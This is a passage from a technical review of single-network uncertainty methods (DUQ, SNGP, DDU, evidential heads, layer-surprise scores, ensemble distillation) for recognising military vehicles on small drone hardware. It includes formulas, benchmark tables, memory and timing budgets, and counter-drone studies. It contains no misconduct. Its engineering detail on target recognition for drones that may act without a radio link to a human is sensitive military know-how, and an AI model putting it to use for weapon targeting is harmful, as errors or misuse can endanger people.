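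The step seems to help in practice. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), it raised one measure of the quality of epistemic uncertainty estimates by 0.10 to 0.11 for each of four single-network methods. The gain may come from better-preserved distances, but limiting the weights also discourages a network from memorising its training images, which could also explain it.

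### DUQ

Van Amersfoort and colleagues replaced the softmax head in a method called deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ. Each class has a centroid e_c, a list of n numbers that marks its centre, and a matrix W_c that picks out the features relevant to that class. The head calculates:

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

K_c is 1 for a crop exactly on the centroid and falls towards 0 as the crop moves away, at a rate set by σ. The head predicts the class with the highest K_c and flags the target as unfamiliar if that value is low. Because the K values don't have to add up to 1 as softmax probabilities do, they can all be near 0 at once, which lets the head represent "none of these".

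Training pulls each image towards the right centroid and pushes it away from the others, while each centroid follows a running average of its own class. To prevent feature collapse, the developer adds a penalty whenever the outputs change too little or too much in response to small changes in the image:

penalty = λ × (‖gradient of the summed K values‖² − 1)²

Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit that the penalty does not mathematically rule out collapse. But it raised AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and house numbers were the unfamiliar input. An ordinary softmax network scored 0.906, better than the method without the penalty, and ensembles of three, five and ten networks scored 0.926, 0.933 and 0.941. The penalty also reduced accuracy on familiar images from 94.2% to 93.2%.

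DUQ took about 25% longer per image than a softmax network, but each training epoch took 103 seconds instead of 21, almost as long as for five ordinary networks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ was also hard to train on larger problems, reaching reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet only after the researchers replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation. Even then, its AUROC on house numbers was 0.887 and varied between runs by about 0.06, a large spread for a component that has to pass acceptance tests.

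### SNGP

Liu and colleagues built the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) on spectral normalisation. It replaces the head with an approximate Gaussian process, which predicts from an input's similarity to training examples and attaches a variance to each prediction. The similarity of two feature lists h and h′ is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). The variance is low near training examples and rises towards 1 far from all of them.

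An exact Gaussian process compares every pair of training images, so 50,000 images would need a table of 2.5 billion numbers. SNGP avoids this with random features, a fixed set of waves whose combined values approximate the similarity formula. For each crop, the onboard software works as follows:

1. It runs the backbone once to get the features h.
2. It calculates D random features, Φ = √(2/D) × cos(Wh + b). W and b are random numbers that never change, and D is usually 1,024.
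3. It multiplies Φ by trained weights β_k to get a logit for each class k.
4. It calculates a variance for each logit, Φᵀ Σ_k Φ.
5. It draws several sets of logits from normal distributions with these means and variances, and averages the softmax results.

The draws in the last step are only random numbers, so they need no further passes. Σ_k is a covariance matrix that the developer builds up in the final training epoch:

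Σ_k⁻¹ = I + sum over training images of p(1 − p) ΦΦᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and p is the network's probability of class k for that image. Each training image reduces the variance for inputs with similar random features, so a crop unlike any training image keeps a high variance. On simple two-dimensional data, Liu and colleagues found that this variance tracked distance from the data better than the final probabilities did, so it may be the better uncertainty score.

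Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with an ensemble of ten on CIFAR-10, using AUPR. This metric summarises the trade-off between catching unfamiliar images and raising false alarms. It is not comparable with AUROC because it depends on how common unfamiliar images are.

| Method | Accuracy | AUPR, house numbers | AUPR, CIFAR-100 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 96.0% | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.91 ms |
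| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.20 ms |
| Gaussian-process head only | 95.9% | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.58 ms |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.25 ms |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.6% | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.10 ms |

SNGP detected unfamiliar inputs better than the ensemble and took about a sixth of the time. However, the researchers used a scoring formula they had found to work better for distance-aware models, which may have favoured SNGP. SNGP also took 60% longer than a single network. Part of that extra time is probably avoidable, because spectral normalisation accounts for 1.3 ms and a trained network does not need to repeat it.

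The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, but notes that it can't represent the uncertainty an ensemble captures when separately trained networks reach different solutions.

### DDU

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) asked in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* whether the special heads of DUQ and SNGP were needed at all. Their method, DDU, keeps the softmax head and trains a residual network with spectral normalisation. The developer then fits a separate Gaussian to each class, with its own mean and its own covariance matrix Σ_c. The log density of class c at features f is:

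log density = −½ × (D_c² + log det Σ_c + constant)

D_c² is the Mahalanobis distance with that class's own matrix, and det Σ_c measures how widely the class spreads. The software adds up the densities of all classes, weighted by how common each was in training, and uses the total in two steps:

1. If the total density is low, it flags the target as unfamiliar and disregards the label.
2. If the density is high, it checks the entropy of the softmax probabilities. High entropy means a familiar but ambiguous target, such as a T-72 behind smoke.

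Mukhoti and colleagues' method separates lack of knowledge from lack of detail in one pass, which predictive entropy from an ensemble does not do. They also made two small changes to the network to preserve more detail. They replaced a shortcut connection that read only one pixel in four with one that averages all four, and they scaled negative values down instead of setting them to zero.

The table gives their results for one large network trained on CIFAR-10. Of the two unfamiliar sets, CIFAR-100 is closer to the training data. It includes tanks and tractors, while CIFAR-10 includes trucks.

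| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| Gaussians without spectral normalisation | 96.0% | 0.961 | 0.909 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of five (predictive entropy) | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 |

DDU matched the ensemble at detecting images very unlike the training data and did slightly worse on images closer to it. SNGP did worse than the ensemble on both, although its developers had reported the opposite using a different measure. Most of DDU's gain on the closer images came from fitting the Gaussians, and spectral normalisation added only 0.004. A developer with a finished residual network could therefore fit Gaussians first and retrain with spectral normalisation only if the results are too weak.

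DDU's gain over softmax depends on the backbone. With a ResNet-50, the gain for house numbers was only 0.01, compared with 0.034 for the network in the table. On ImageNet-O, a set of pictures chosen because they fool classifiers, Mukhoti and colleagues measured 0.594 for DDU with a ResNet-50, 0.555 for an ensemble of three and 0.507 for softmax. Even DDU's 0.594 is only a little better than guessing. With VGG-16, an older network that has no residual connections, DDU scored 0.517, below the ensemble's 0.566.

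### What the extra step costs on board

The table below assumes a backbone with 768 features (as in ViT-Base), ten vehicle classes and 32-bit numbers. DUQ's centroids have 256 numbers each. SNGP has 1,024 random features and a separate matrix for each class.

| Method | Extra memory | Extra multiplications per crop | Change to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, shared matrix | 2.4 MB | 0.6 million | None, then one pass through the training images |
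| DUQ | 7.9 MB | 2 million | New head, new loss and gradient penalty |
| DDU | 24 MB | 5.9 million | Spectral normalisation, then one pass through the training images |
| SNGP | 45 MB | 11 million | Spectral normalisation and new head |

The shared covariance matrix has 768 × 768, or about 590,000, entries, and DDU needs ten matrices of that size. Even SNGP's 11 million multiplications are less than a thousandth of the 17 billion in a ViT-Base pass. Reading the matrices from memory matters more, but reading 45 MB takes only 0.4 ms at the Orin Nano's top memory speed. All four methods should therefore fit into the 3 ms that Scaleout's drone had free, if the software is efficient. It may not be, given the measured slowdowns of 25% for DUQ and 60% for SNGP.

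Wider features increase memory use and reading time. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so ten DDU matrices, one per class, occupy 168 MB and take 1.6 ms to read. With a hundred classes, the matrices would occupy 1.7 GB and take 16 ms to read, half the duration of a frame. A developer can avoid this by sharing one matrix between classes or compressing the features first.

DDU also needs many images of every class. Inverting a covariance matrix for 768 features takes at least 769 images, and near-identical video frames hardly count as separate ones. A developer with 200 pictures of a rare launcher would have to share one matrix across classes or add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, which makes the distances less exact.

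These methods were designed for classifiers that produce one feature list per image. A detector such as Scaleout's, which draws boxes around vehicles and labels them in one pass, doesn't produce a separate list for each vehicle, so the developer would have to collect features from the part of the network that produced each box.

But these networks are easier to update than an ensemble. Lee and colleagues show that a developer can add a new class by averaging its features and adjusting the shared matrix, without retraining the network. If one flight brings back pictures of a new vehicle, the next flight could carry an update of a few megabytes.

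### When distance is a poor guide

Spectral normalisation may not move the T-62 in the worked example out of the T-72 cluster. The two-sided inequality preserves distances already present in the images, and two tank variants at 3 km may differ by only a few pixels. Shifting the crop slightly or turning the turret could change far more pixels than swapping the variants. Liu and colleagues argue that the two limits together tend to preserve meaningful differences instead of pixel differences, but the inequality does not specify which differences matter to a tank crew.

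The constraint can also make familiar vehicles look unfamiliar. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a classifier with two inputs, only one of which affects the label. The classifier should flag an extreme value of the other input if it is a medical measurement, but ignore it if it is the temperature on a distant planet. Forcing a network to stay sensitive to its inputs preserves both kinds of information, so the network may represent a T-72 on snow very differently from T-72s on grass, and a new camera may shift its representation of every vehicle.

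Mukhoti and colleagues' tests reward this behaviour. In one, they treated blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged CIFAR-10 pictures as unfamiliar and counted low density from DDU as a success. On a drone, giving low density to a blurred picture of a familiar vehicle, such as a T-72, would be a false alarm. An evaluator should therefore ask for scores on familiar vehicles in new terrain, weather and sensor settings, as well as on unfamiliar vehicles. Performance can vary unpredictably between datasets. In Awais and colleagues' ship study, a feature-distance score worked well on tankers in one dataset but was no better than guessing in the other.

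How much accuracy the network loses depends on how tightly the developer sets the limits. With a very low c, each residual block can add almost nothing to its input, so the network learns little. Liu and colleagues recommend trying several values and keeping the smallest that does not reduce accuracy. This avoids the loss on familiar vehicles, but the developer then sets the strength of the protection by accuracy rather than by how well the network detects unfamiliar vehicles.

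### A defence contractor's test

*Interpretable Learning with Distance Aware Radial Basis Function Networks* (Cramer and Allen, 2024) proposes a version of DUQ for defence use. (A radial basis function depends only on distance from a centre, as K_c does.) Cramer and Allen, of the American company Lone Star Analysis, presented the paper at I/ITSEC, a military training and simulation conference. In their example, a classifier trained on drones and birds encounters a balloon. A softmax network has to choose drone or bird, while a distance-aware network can reject both.

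The network accepts a label only if it passes two checks. The highest K value must be at least 0.7, which rejects targets far from every centroid. A ratio comparing that value with those of the other classes must also be at least 0.7, which rejects targets close to more than one centroid.

The experiments used handwritten digits and pictures of clothing instead of drones and birds. Cramer and Allen trained both networks on clear digits only.

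| Test images | Rejected by softmax network | Rejected by distance-aware network |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digits (familiar) | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Set with ambiguous digits | 24.9% | 80.8% |
| Clothing (unfamiliar) | 80.0% | 99.9% |

The distance-aware network accepted only 0.1% of the clothing, compared with 20% for softmax, but it also rejected about thirteen times as many clear digits. A stricter softmax threshold would also have rejected more clothing, and the paper does not compare the two networks at the same false-alarm rate, so these figures don't show which score is better. If the distance-aware network's 14.1% false-alarm rate carried over to video at 30 frames a second, a drone would raise about four false alarms a second while watching a familiar vehicle.

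Cramer and Allen suggest that tasks such as weapons targeting use higher thresholds and that doubtful cases go to a human reviewer, but a drone without a radio link cannot reach one.

### Newer versions

Recent work mostly keeps the same two parts, a backbone that preserves distances and a head that measures them. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) still describes spectral normalisation as the best compromise between stability and computation. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) uses it to predict wear in machines.

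One alternative, which *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) describes for predicting quantities, is to attach the raw input to the features. Two different inputs then always have different features, so complete collapse is impossible. This would work badly for a recogniser, because the roughly 150,000 pixel values in a 224 by 224 colour crop would dominate the 768 learned features and turn the score into a measure of background and lighting.

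Developers who start from a large pretrained backbone may not want to retrain it with spectral normalisation. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) constrains only a small new head on a vision transformer, the family that includes ViT-Base. The method is meant for classes that closely resemble each other, as tank variants do. The constraint limits only how much the head can stretch distances between inputs. The paper assumes that pretraining has already kept the backbone from collapsing different inputs together, which needs checking on vehicles that were probably rare in the pretraining images.

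In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a network that predicts a direction vector, whose length should be exactly 1, and a separate magnitude R. The uncertainty score is R times the difference between the vector's length and 1. The method needs one pass and no covariance matrices.

On CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC averaged 0.894 over unfamiliar images near to and far from the training classes when training included blended pictures of different classes, but only 0.850 without them. Softmax confidence averaged 0.879. A simpler distance method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of its nearest training images, did better at 0.910. It must store features for the training images, but 10,000 vehicle crops with 768 features each would take only 31 MB.

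When Choi and colleagues tested the new score on two crescent-shaped clusters, it was highest near the boundary between the classes and fell with distance from it. Uncertainty based on softmax confidence follows the same pattern, so a tractor far from both the tanks and the trucks might again receive a low uncertainty score.

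## Evidential outputs and scores taken from an ordinary network

The uncertainty scores that need the least computation use numbers that a classifier already produces for every crop, so they add almost nothing to its running time. They need no second pass through the network and no record of the training features. A supplier that proposes an ensemble or a distance-aware network should therefore show that its method detects more unfamiliar targets than these scores do. Evidential deep learning adds nearly as little computation on board, but the developer has to change the network's last layer and train it with a different loss (the quantity that training minimises).

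### Three scores from one set of logits

Three common scores start from the head's logits, z_1 to z_K, or from the softmax probabilities p(k) that they produce. One is entropy, with the same formula as for ensembles. The other two are:

confidence score = 1 − highest p(k)

energy = −log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The table applies all three to the T-72 and tractor from the first softmax example, and to two more invented vehicles.

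| Vehicle | Logits (T-72, BMP-2, truck) | Confidence score | Entropy (bits) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear T-72 | 6, 2, 1 | 0.02 | 0.19 | −6.02 |
| T-72 behind smoke | 3, 2.3, 1.2 | 0.40 | 1.29 | −3.51 |
| Tractor (unfamiliar) | 1, −3, −4 | 0.02 | 0.19 | −1.02 |
| T-62 (unfamiliar) | 6.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −6.51 |

Confidence and entropy give the tractor the same score as the clear T-72, and any threshold that flagged the tractor would also flag the T-72 behind smoke. The tractor has the highest energy because all its logits are low, so an energy threshold of −3 would flag it and accept both T-72s. All three scores miss the T-62, which matches the T-72 class more strongly than a real T-72 does.

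Energy will not always do this well. Ordinary training minimises −log p(correct class), which stays the same if 5 is added to every logit. The loss therefore doesn't control the overall level of the logits, which is what energy measures. In the earlier two-feature example, where the logits were x and −x, a typical T-72 at x = 2 has an energy of −2.02 and the tractor at x = 10 has −10, so the tractor would score as more familiar than the T-72.

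With ten vehicle types, computing each score takes about ten exponentials or logarithms, and the developer can set the threshold using only images of familiar vehicles. The one practical obstacle is that some exported classifiers output only probabilities, which aren't enough to recover the energy score, so a buyer who wants to use it would need to ask for the logits.

### Surprise between layers

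An image can disturb a network's intermediate layers while the final probabilities still look confident. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, use this to build a score for microcontrollers. Unlike TCUQ, the same team's method for comparing successive outputs, it stores nothing between images. It works as follows:

1. At two points in the network, the software compresses one layer's output into a short list of numbers.
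2. A tiny extra head uses that list to predict the next layer's output. For each of the d channels, it gives an expected value μ_i and a spread s_i.
3. The network calculates the real values a_i anyway, so the software can compare them with the prediction:

surprise = (1/d) × sum of [(a_i − μ_i) / s_i]²

4. It takes a weighted average of the two surprises, S, and can combine it with the classifier's lack of confidence, m:

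U = 1 / [1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁S − β₂m)]

If the head predicts 2.0 with a spread of 0.5 and the real value is 3.5, that channel contributes 9. On familiar images, the average should be about 1. Computing S requires no labels, but the developer fits the three β values on labelled examples that include corrupted or unfamiliar ones.

Lamaakal and colleagues report that SNAP-UQ adds no more than about 2% extra computation. They also report that a small photo classifier took 83 ms per image with SNAP-UQ on the larger of two microcontrollers, compared with 95 ms for the same network with plain entropy. Extra heads can't make a network faster, so the saving probably comes from merged operations in the SNAP-UQ version, and the 2% is the better guide to the overhead.

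SNAP-UQ reached an AUROC of 0.94 with CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, compared with 0.88 for plain softmax and 0.92 for a deep ensemble. Other figures in the same table look unreliable. Softmax scored 0.07 at separating handwritten digits from clothing, so low that reversing the score would have given 0.93. For spoken commands, all seven rival methods have identical figures in two tests.

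The score also rises when a familiar image is damaged. On a stream that mixed clean and corrupted digits, Lamaakal and colleagues detected falling accuracy after a median of 24 images, compared with 42 for the plain network. This would help a drone detect that smoke or a dirty lens had made its labels unreliable, but it would also flag known vehicles in the degraded images. A T-62 may still get a low score even if the training data included none.

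### Counting evidence for each class

A softmax classifier has no way to report that it has little basis for any answer. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, added one. (Kaplan works at the US Army Research Laboratory.) They replaced softmax with a layer whose outputs cannot be negative, and treated each output e_k as the amount of evidence for class k. The other quantities follow from it:

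α_k = e_k + 1

S = α_1 + α_2 + … + α_K

p(k) = α_k / S

u = K / S

The last quantity, u, is called vacuity. It is 1 when there is no evidence for any class and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates.

The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every possible set of class probabilities:

density ∝ p_1^(α_1 − 1) × p_2^(α_2 − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

With no evidence, every α is 1 and all sets of probabilities are equally likely. As evidence grows, the distribution narrows around its average, which is the p(k) above. An evidential network predicts this spread in one pass, without an ensemble.

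| Vehicle | Evidence (T-72, BMP-2, truck) | S | Class probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear T-72 | 57, 0, 0 | 60 | 97%, 2%, 2% | 0.05 |
| Grey block at long range | 19, 19, 19 | 60 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.05 |
| Tractor, as intended | 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.75 |
| Tractor that resembles a T-72 to the network | 97, 0, 0 | 100 | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.03 |

Vacuity could add information about the grey block that entropy doesn't give. The block has the highest possible entropy, so an entropy threshold would flag it before the tractor. But its vacuity is low, because the network has learned from many such images that they could be any of the three. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) calls this case "balanced and certain".

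Vacuity is not independent of confidence, however. Every α is at least 1, so each class keeps a probability of at least 1/S, and the highest probability cannot exceed:

1 − u × (K − 1) / K

With three classes, an image with a vacuity of 0.75 can have a confidence of at most 50%. Images with high vacuity therefore also have low confidence, and an ordinary confidence threshold on the same network would probably flag them too. Vacuity can help only by distinguishing among low-confidence images.

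### Why evidence need not fall far from the data

Sensoy and colleagues train the network with this loss, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

loss = sum over classes of [(y_k − p(k))² + p(k)(1 − p(k)) / (S + 1)] + λ × KL

The squared term penalises wrong probabilities. The next term is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as evidence grows. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term penalises evidence for the wrong classes by measuring how far that evidence moves the distribution from the flat distribution that represents no evidence. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, so the network can learn to classify before the full penalty applies.

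This loss covers only the training images, which include no tractors. Training raises the evidence for T-72s in pictures of T-72s, but no term in the loss measures how far an image lies from the training data. The loss therefore does not directly control how much evidence the network outputs for a picture of a tractor.

The two-feature example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the head assigns evidence of 10x to "T-72" when x is positive and −10x to "truck" when x is negative. A typical T-72 at x = 2 gets evidence of 20 and a vacuity of 2/22, or 0.09. The tractor at x = 10 gets evidence of 100 and a vacuity of only 0.02. Vacuity reaches 1 at x = 0, halfway between the two known classes, so in this example it measures nearness to the boundary between tanks and trucks.

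In practice, evidential networks often do give higher uncertainty for unusual images, perhaps because these images activate the learned patterns only weakly. Sensoy and colleagues rotated a handwritten 1 and found that the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees, while a softmax network confidently gave wrong digits. A developer can also add unfamiliar objects to the training set and penalise any evidence the network produces in response to them. The loss then covers unfamiliar inputs directly, but a network trained to produce no evidence when shown tractors and buses may still produce plenty when shown a tank it has never seen.

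### Can a loss teach a network what it does not know?

Bengs and colleagues (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that a network has difficulty learning its own epistemic uncertainty by minimising a loss over predicted distributions. This objection is more basic and applies to familiar images as well as unfamiliar ones. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a paper on predicting clicks on search results, summarises later proofs that such losses are lowest when the predicted distribution collapses to a single point. For an evidential classifier, that means unlimited evidence and zero vacuity.

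Suppose one kind of smoky image turns out to be a T-72 60% of the time, a BMP-2 30% and a truck 10%. If the network predicts exactly those probabilities, the squared term averages 0.54 however much evidence the network outputs. The variance term adds 0.54 / (S + 1), which is 0.049 when S is 10 and 0.005 when S is 100. The variance term therefore always makes the sum of the two terms fall as evidence increases, whether the developer has 50 such images or 50,000.

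The KL penalty limits the evidence for ambiguous images, because some of that evidence always supports a wrong class. For clear pictures of T-72s the penalty can fall to zero, so their evidence can keep growing as long as training continues. Vacuity therefore depends partly on λ and on when the developer stops training, neither of which measures how much data the network was trained on. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) adds that an evidential network's uncertainty can increase with more data, whereas epistemic uncertainty should decrease.

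The usual defence of evidential learning is that it is a useful heuristic. The click-model paper takes this view and reports that stopping training early and penalising overconfident distributions can prevent the collapse. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) acknowledges that many researchers consider these methods state of the art for tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, accept that the methods can work well in practice, but conclude that they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates.

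The heuristic defence is reasonable if vacuity is used only to flag unfamiliar targets. Vacuity then only has to be higher for a tractor than for a T-72, which is possible even if it doesn't measure ignorance correctly. But there is no theoretical reason to expect the right order on new data, so good results on digits or photographs are weak evidence about vehicles. Shen and colleagues found that accounting for uncertainty in the network's own weights helps but requires more computation. If that means several passes, the method loses its main advantage on a small drone.

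### An evidential output on a Jetson

Sudhakar and colleagues measured the computing resources an evidential output uses on the Jetson AGX Orin, with the same distance-estimating network they used to test ensembles. Like an evidential classifier, their version learns its epistemic uncertainty through the loss, but it predicts a distribution over distances and so has no classes or vacuity. The quality column gives the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a method assigns more probability to the true distances. The indoor test videos came from a dataset the networks had not trained on.

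| Method | Energy added per image | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric output only | 10 mJ | 4.10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 1,854 mJ | 3.87 |
| Evidential output | 30 mJ | 3.51 |
| Ensemble of ten | 1,857 mJ | 1.33 |
| Evidential output with UfM* | 74 mJ | 1.12 |

The ordinary pass uses about 206 mJ, so the additional 30 mJ is an increase of roughly 15%. A classifier's evidential head should add less, because it produces a few numbers per crop instead of several per pixel.

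The evidential network scored far worse than the ensemble. The gap of 2.18 on this logarithmic scale means that the ensemble typically gave the true distance about nine times the probability density. This is partly because the ensemble's distance estimates were slightly better, with 70% within 25% of the truth, compared with 67% for the evidential network. The evidential network did slightly better on one of the two calibration errors, at 0.16 compared with 0.18. Likelihood penalises confident mistakes very heavily, so a small share of the estimates may account for much of the gap.

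The evidential output still performed better than ten dropout passes, which added about 60 times as much energy use. Combined with UfM*, which compares successive views, it also performed better than the ensemble, but only for static scenes.

### Evidential heads in counter-drone systems

Military tests of evidential classifiers are scarce. *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a page from the US–British defence research programme DAIS, proposes using them for target classification so that a system can warn its operators when conditions no longer match those in its training. DAIS had tested its initial methods only on simulated and academic data, and it says that more work is needed to develop suitable military datasets.

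Two 2026 studies from the University of Amsterdam come closer, with systems that detect drones. Both measure whether uncertainty is higher when the system makes a mistake, but neither tests this on a type of target absent from training, so their results are only indirect evidence about unfamiliar targets.

Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) ran three experiments in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*. In the most favourable one, a system used video, sound and radio signals to detect whether a drone was present. They kept the trained backbones, fitted an evidential head for each sensor and averaged the three outputs. With noise added to the video and sound, accuracy was 97.2%, compared with 92.4% for the best ordinary system.

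The test set had only 33 ten-second clips, which the researchers cut into 1,320 segments. Allowing for the small number of clips, the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.6 to 11 points. The ordinary system also combined its sensors with learned weights, while the evidential system used a plain average. Those weights came from clean recordings and may have worked poorly on the noisy test, so the evidential heads may not account for the whole gain.

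Vacuity itself added little. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones. The simpler score is entropy in the first two rows and one minus the detector's confidence in the others. The second row uses Dempster–Shafer fusion, a rule that gives more weight to sensors with more evidence.

| Test | Vacuity | Simpler score |
|---|---|---|
| Drone or no drone, sensors averaged | 0.880 | 0.942 |
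| Drone or no drone, Dempster–Shafer fusion | 0.935 | 0.942 |
| Drones marked in video, all detections | 0.960 | 0.957 |
| Drones marked in video, confident detections only | 0.819 | 0.868 |

When there are two classes and no evidence for the less likely one, the highest probability is exactly 1 − u/2, where u is vacuity, so vacuity and entropy rank those answers in the same order. This helps explain the first two rows. Vacuity ranked errors better in two other conditions, but the system was much less accurate in both.

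The high figures in the third row are also less useful than they look, because about 85% of those detections were errors, most with low scores that any method would rank correctly. A weapon or an operator would act on the confident detections, where vacuity did slightly worse than the detector's own confidence. When Golovchits and colleagues cropped the detected objects and ran the same networks on the crops, vacuity's figure fell to between 0.60 and 0.71. Vacuity may therefore work poorly in two-stage recognisers, although the team did not retrain the networks on crops.

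The team also tried to save computation by ignoring any sensor whose vacuity was too high. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 91.8%, and time per segment rose from 5.45 to 5.71 ms because the software still ran every sensor's backbone and also had to decide which sensors to ignore. Golovchits and colleagues estimate that skipping the ignored sensors' backbones would cut the time to about 4.2 ms, but it would not restore the lost accuracy.

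Adding an evidential head can also disrupt other parts of a working system. In the thermal-video experiment, tracking accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.562, but the number of frames in which the system marked a nonexistent drone rose from 80 to 290. In one version of the third experiment, almost no detections passed the tracker's existing thresholds. A plausible cause is that evidential scores are lower than the scores those thresholds were set for, but two other versions with the same kind of score did not have this problem. A developer who changes the head should expect to retune and retest everything that uses its output.

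Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, combined a colour camera with a thermal one. Each camera had its own detector, with an evidential head for the class and a second head that estimated the variance of the bounding box's position and size. On an A100 data-centre GPU, the two-camera system ran at 38 to 41 frames a second and a single camera at about 80. The researchers warn that two detectors may be too slow on edge hardware.

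They then tested which uncertainty better detected badly placed boxes, meaning those that overlapped the true box by less than half. The combined vacuity reached an AUROC of 0.626 and the box variance 0.739. This is unsurprising, because a detector can be sure that it sees a drone but unsure where the drone's edges are. With the thermal camera alone the order reversed, to 0.757 for vacuity and 0.560 for variance, so the advantage of box variance may not carry over to another sensor.

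Suttorp and colleagues also added a flag meant to suppress a detection when its combined vacuity was too high. They tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, but the flag never fired because vacuity never exceeded 0.046 among detections that had otherwise passed.

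## Distilling an ensemble into one network and compressing it for the chip

An evidential network has to learn its uncertainty from class labels, which contain no information about how uncertain it should be. Distillation provides a more direct target. The developer trains an ensemble, called the teacher, on the ground, then trains a single network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's outputs. Only the student flies, usually after the developer has compressed it to run faster on the chip.

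Distillation and compression can each damage the uncertainty score while leaving the predicted class labels almost unchanged. A supplier's accuracy figures after either step therefore don't show whether the recogniser still flags unfamiliar targets.

### Copying the average

In plain distillation, the student learns the ensemble's average prediction. If p̄(k) is the average probability for class k and q(k) is the student's, training minimises:

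loss = −[p̄(1) log q(1) + … + p̄(K) log q(K)]

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the average. But the average can hide disagreement, as it did for the smoky T-72 and the tractor. A two-class example shows what the student loses:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member is sure, but of different classes | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
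| Both members find the image ambiguous | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 bits |

The student gets the same target for both images, so it cannot learn that the ensemble members disagreed about only one of them. It can still learn which images have a spread-out average prediction, so the entropy of its output may remain a useful score.

Experiments differ on how useful distillation is. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) distilled 100 networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into one. The distilled network mislabelled 6.7% of familiar images, compared with 6.2% for the ensemble and 8.0% for one ordinary network. But it was worse than the ordinary network at detecting unfamiliar images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with an AUROC of 0.869 compared with 0.889.

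In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) found a small gain instead. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, their plain student reached 0.911, compared with 0.894 for one network and 0.915 for the ensemble's predictive entropy. However, the student was less well calibrated than the ensemble. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.5% for the ensemble, 6.4% for one network and 6.9% for the student.

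### A student that outputs a spread of predictions

Malinin and colleagues proposed a student that learns how the members' predictions are spread. Like an evidential network, it outputs a value α_k for each class, and these define a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities. The developer runs every training image through all the members, stores their separate predictions, and trains the student to give those predictions a high density. The loss for one image is:

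loss = sum over classes of [log Γ(α_k) − (α_k − 1) × L_k] − log Γ(S)

L_k is the average of log p_m(k) over the members, S is the sum of the α values, and Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial.

This loss separates the two images in the table. When both members predict 50% for each class, the loss keeps falling as the α values rise together, which narrows the distribution around 50%. When one member predicts 90–10 and the other 10–90, the loss is lowest with both α values at about 0.65, which gives a very wide distribution. The onboard software calculates mutual information directly from the α values after one forward pass.

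The student is hard to train because the ensemble members are nearly certain about most familiar images, while its own distribution starts out centred on equal probabilities. Malinin and colleagues found it essential to soften the predictions at first, by dividing all logits by a number called the temperature, and then lower the temperature to 1 as training progressed.

The table gives their AUROC for detecting TinyImageNet pictures. The ensemble and the Dirichlet student use mutual information as the score.

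| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.889 | 0.705 |
| Ensemble of 100 | 0.914 | 0.817 |
| Plain student | 0.869 | 0.685 |
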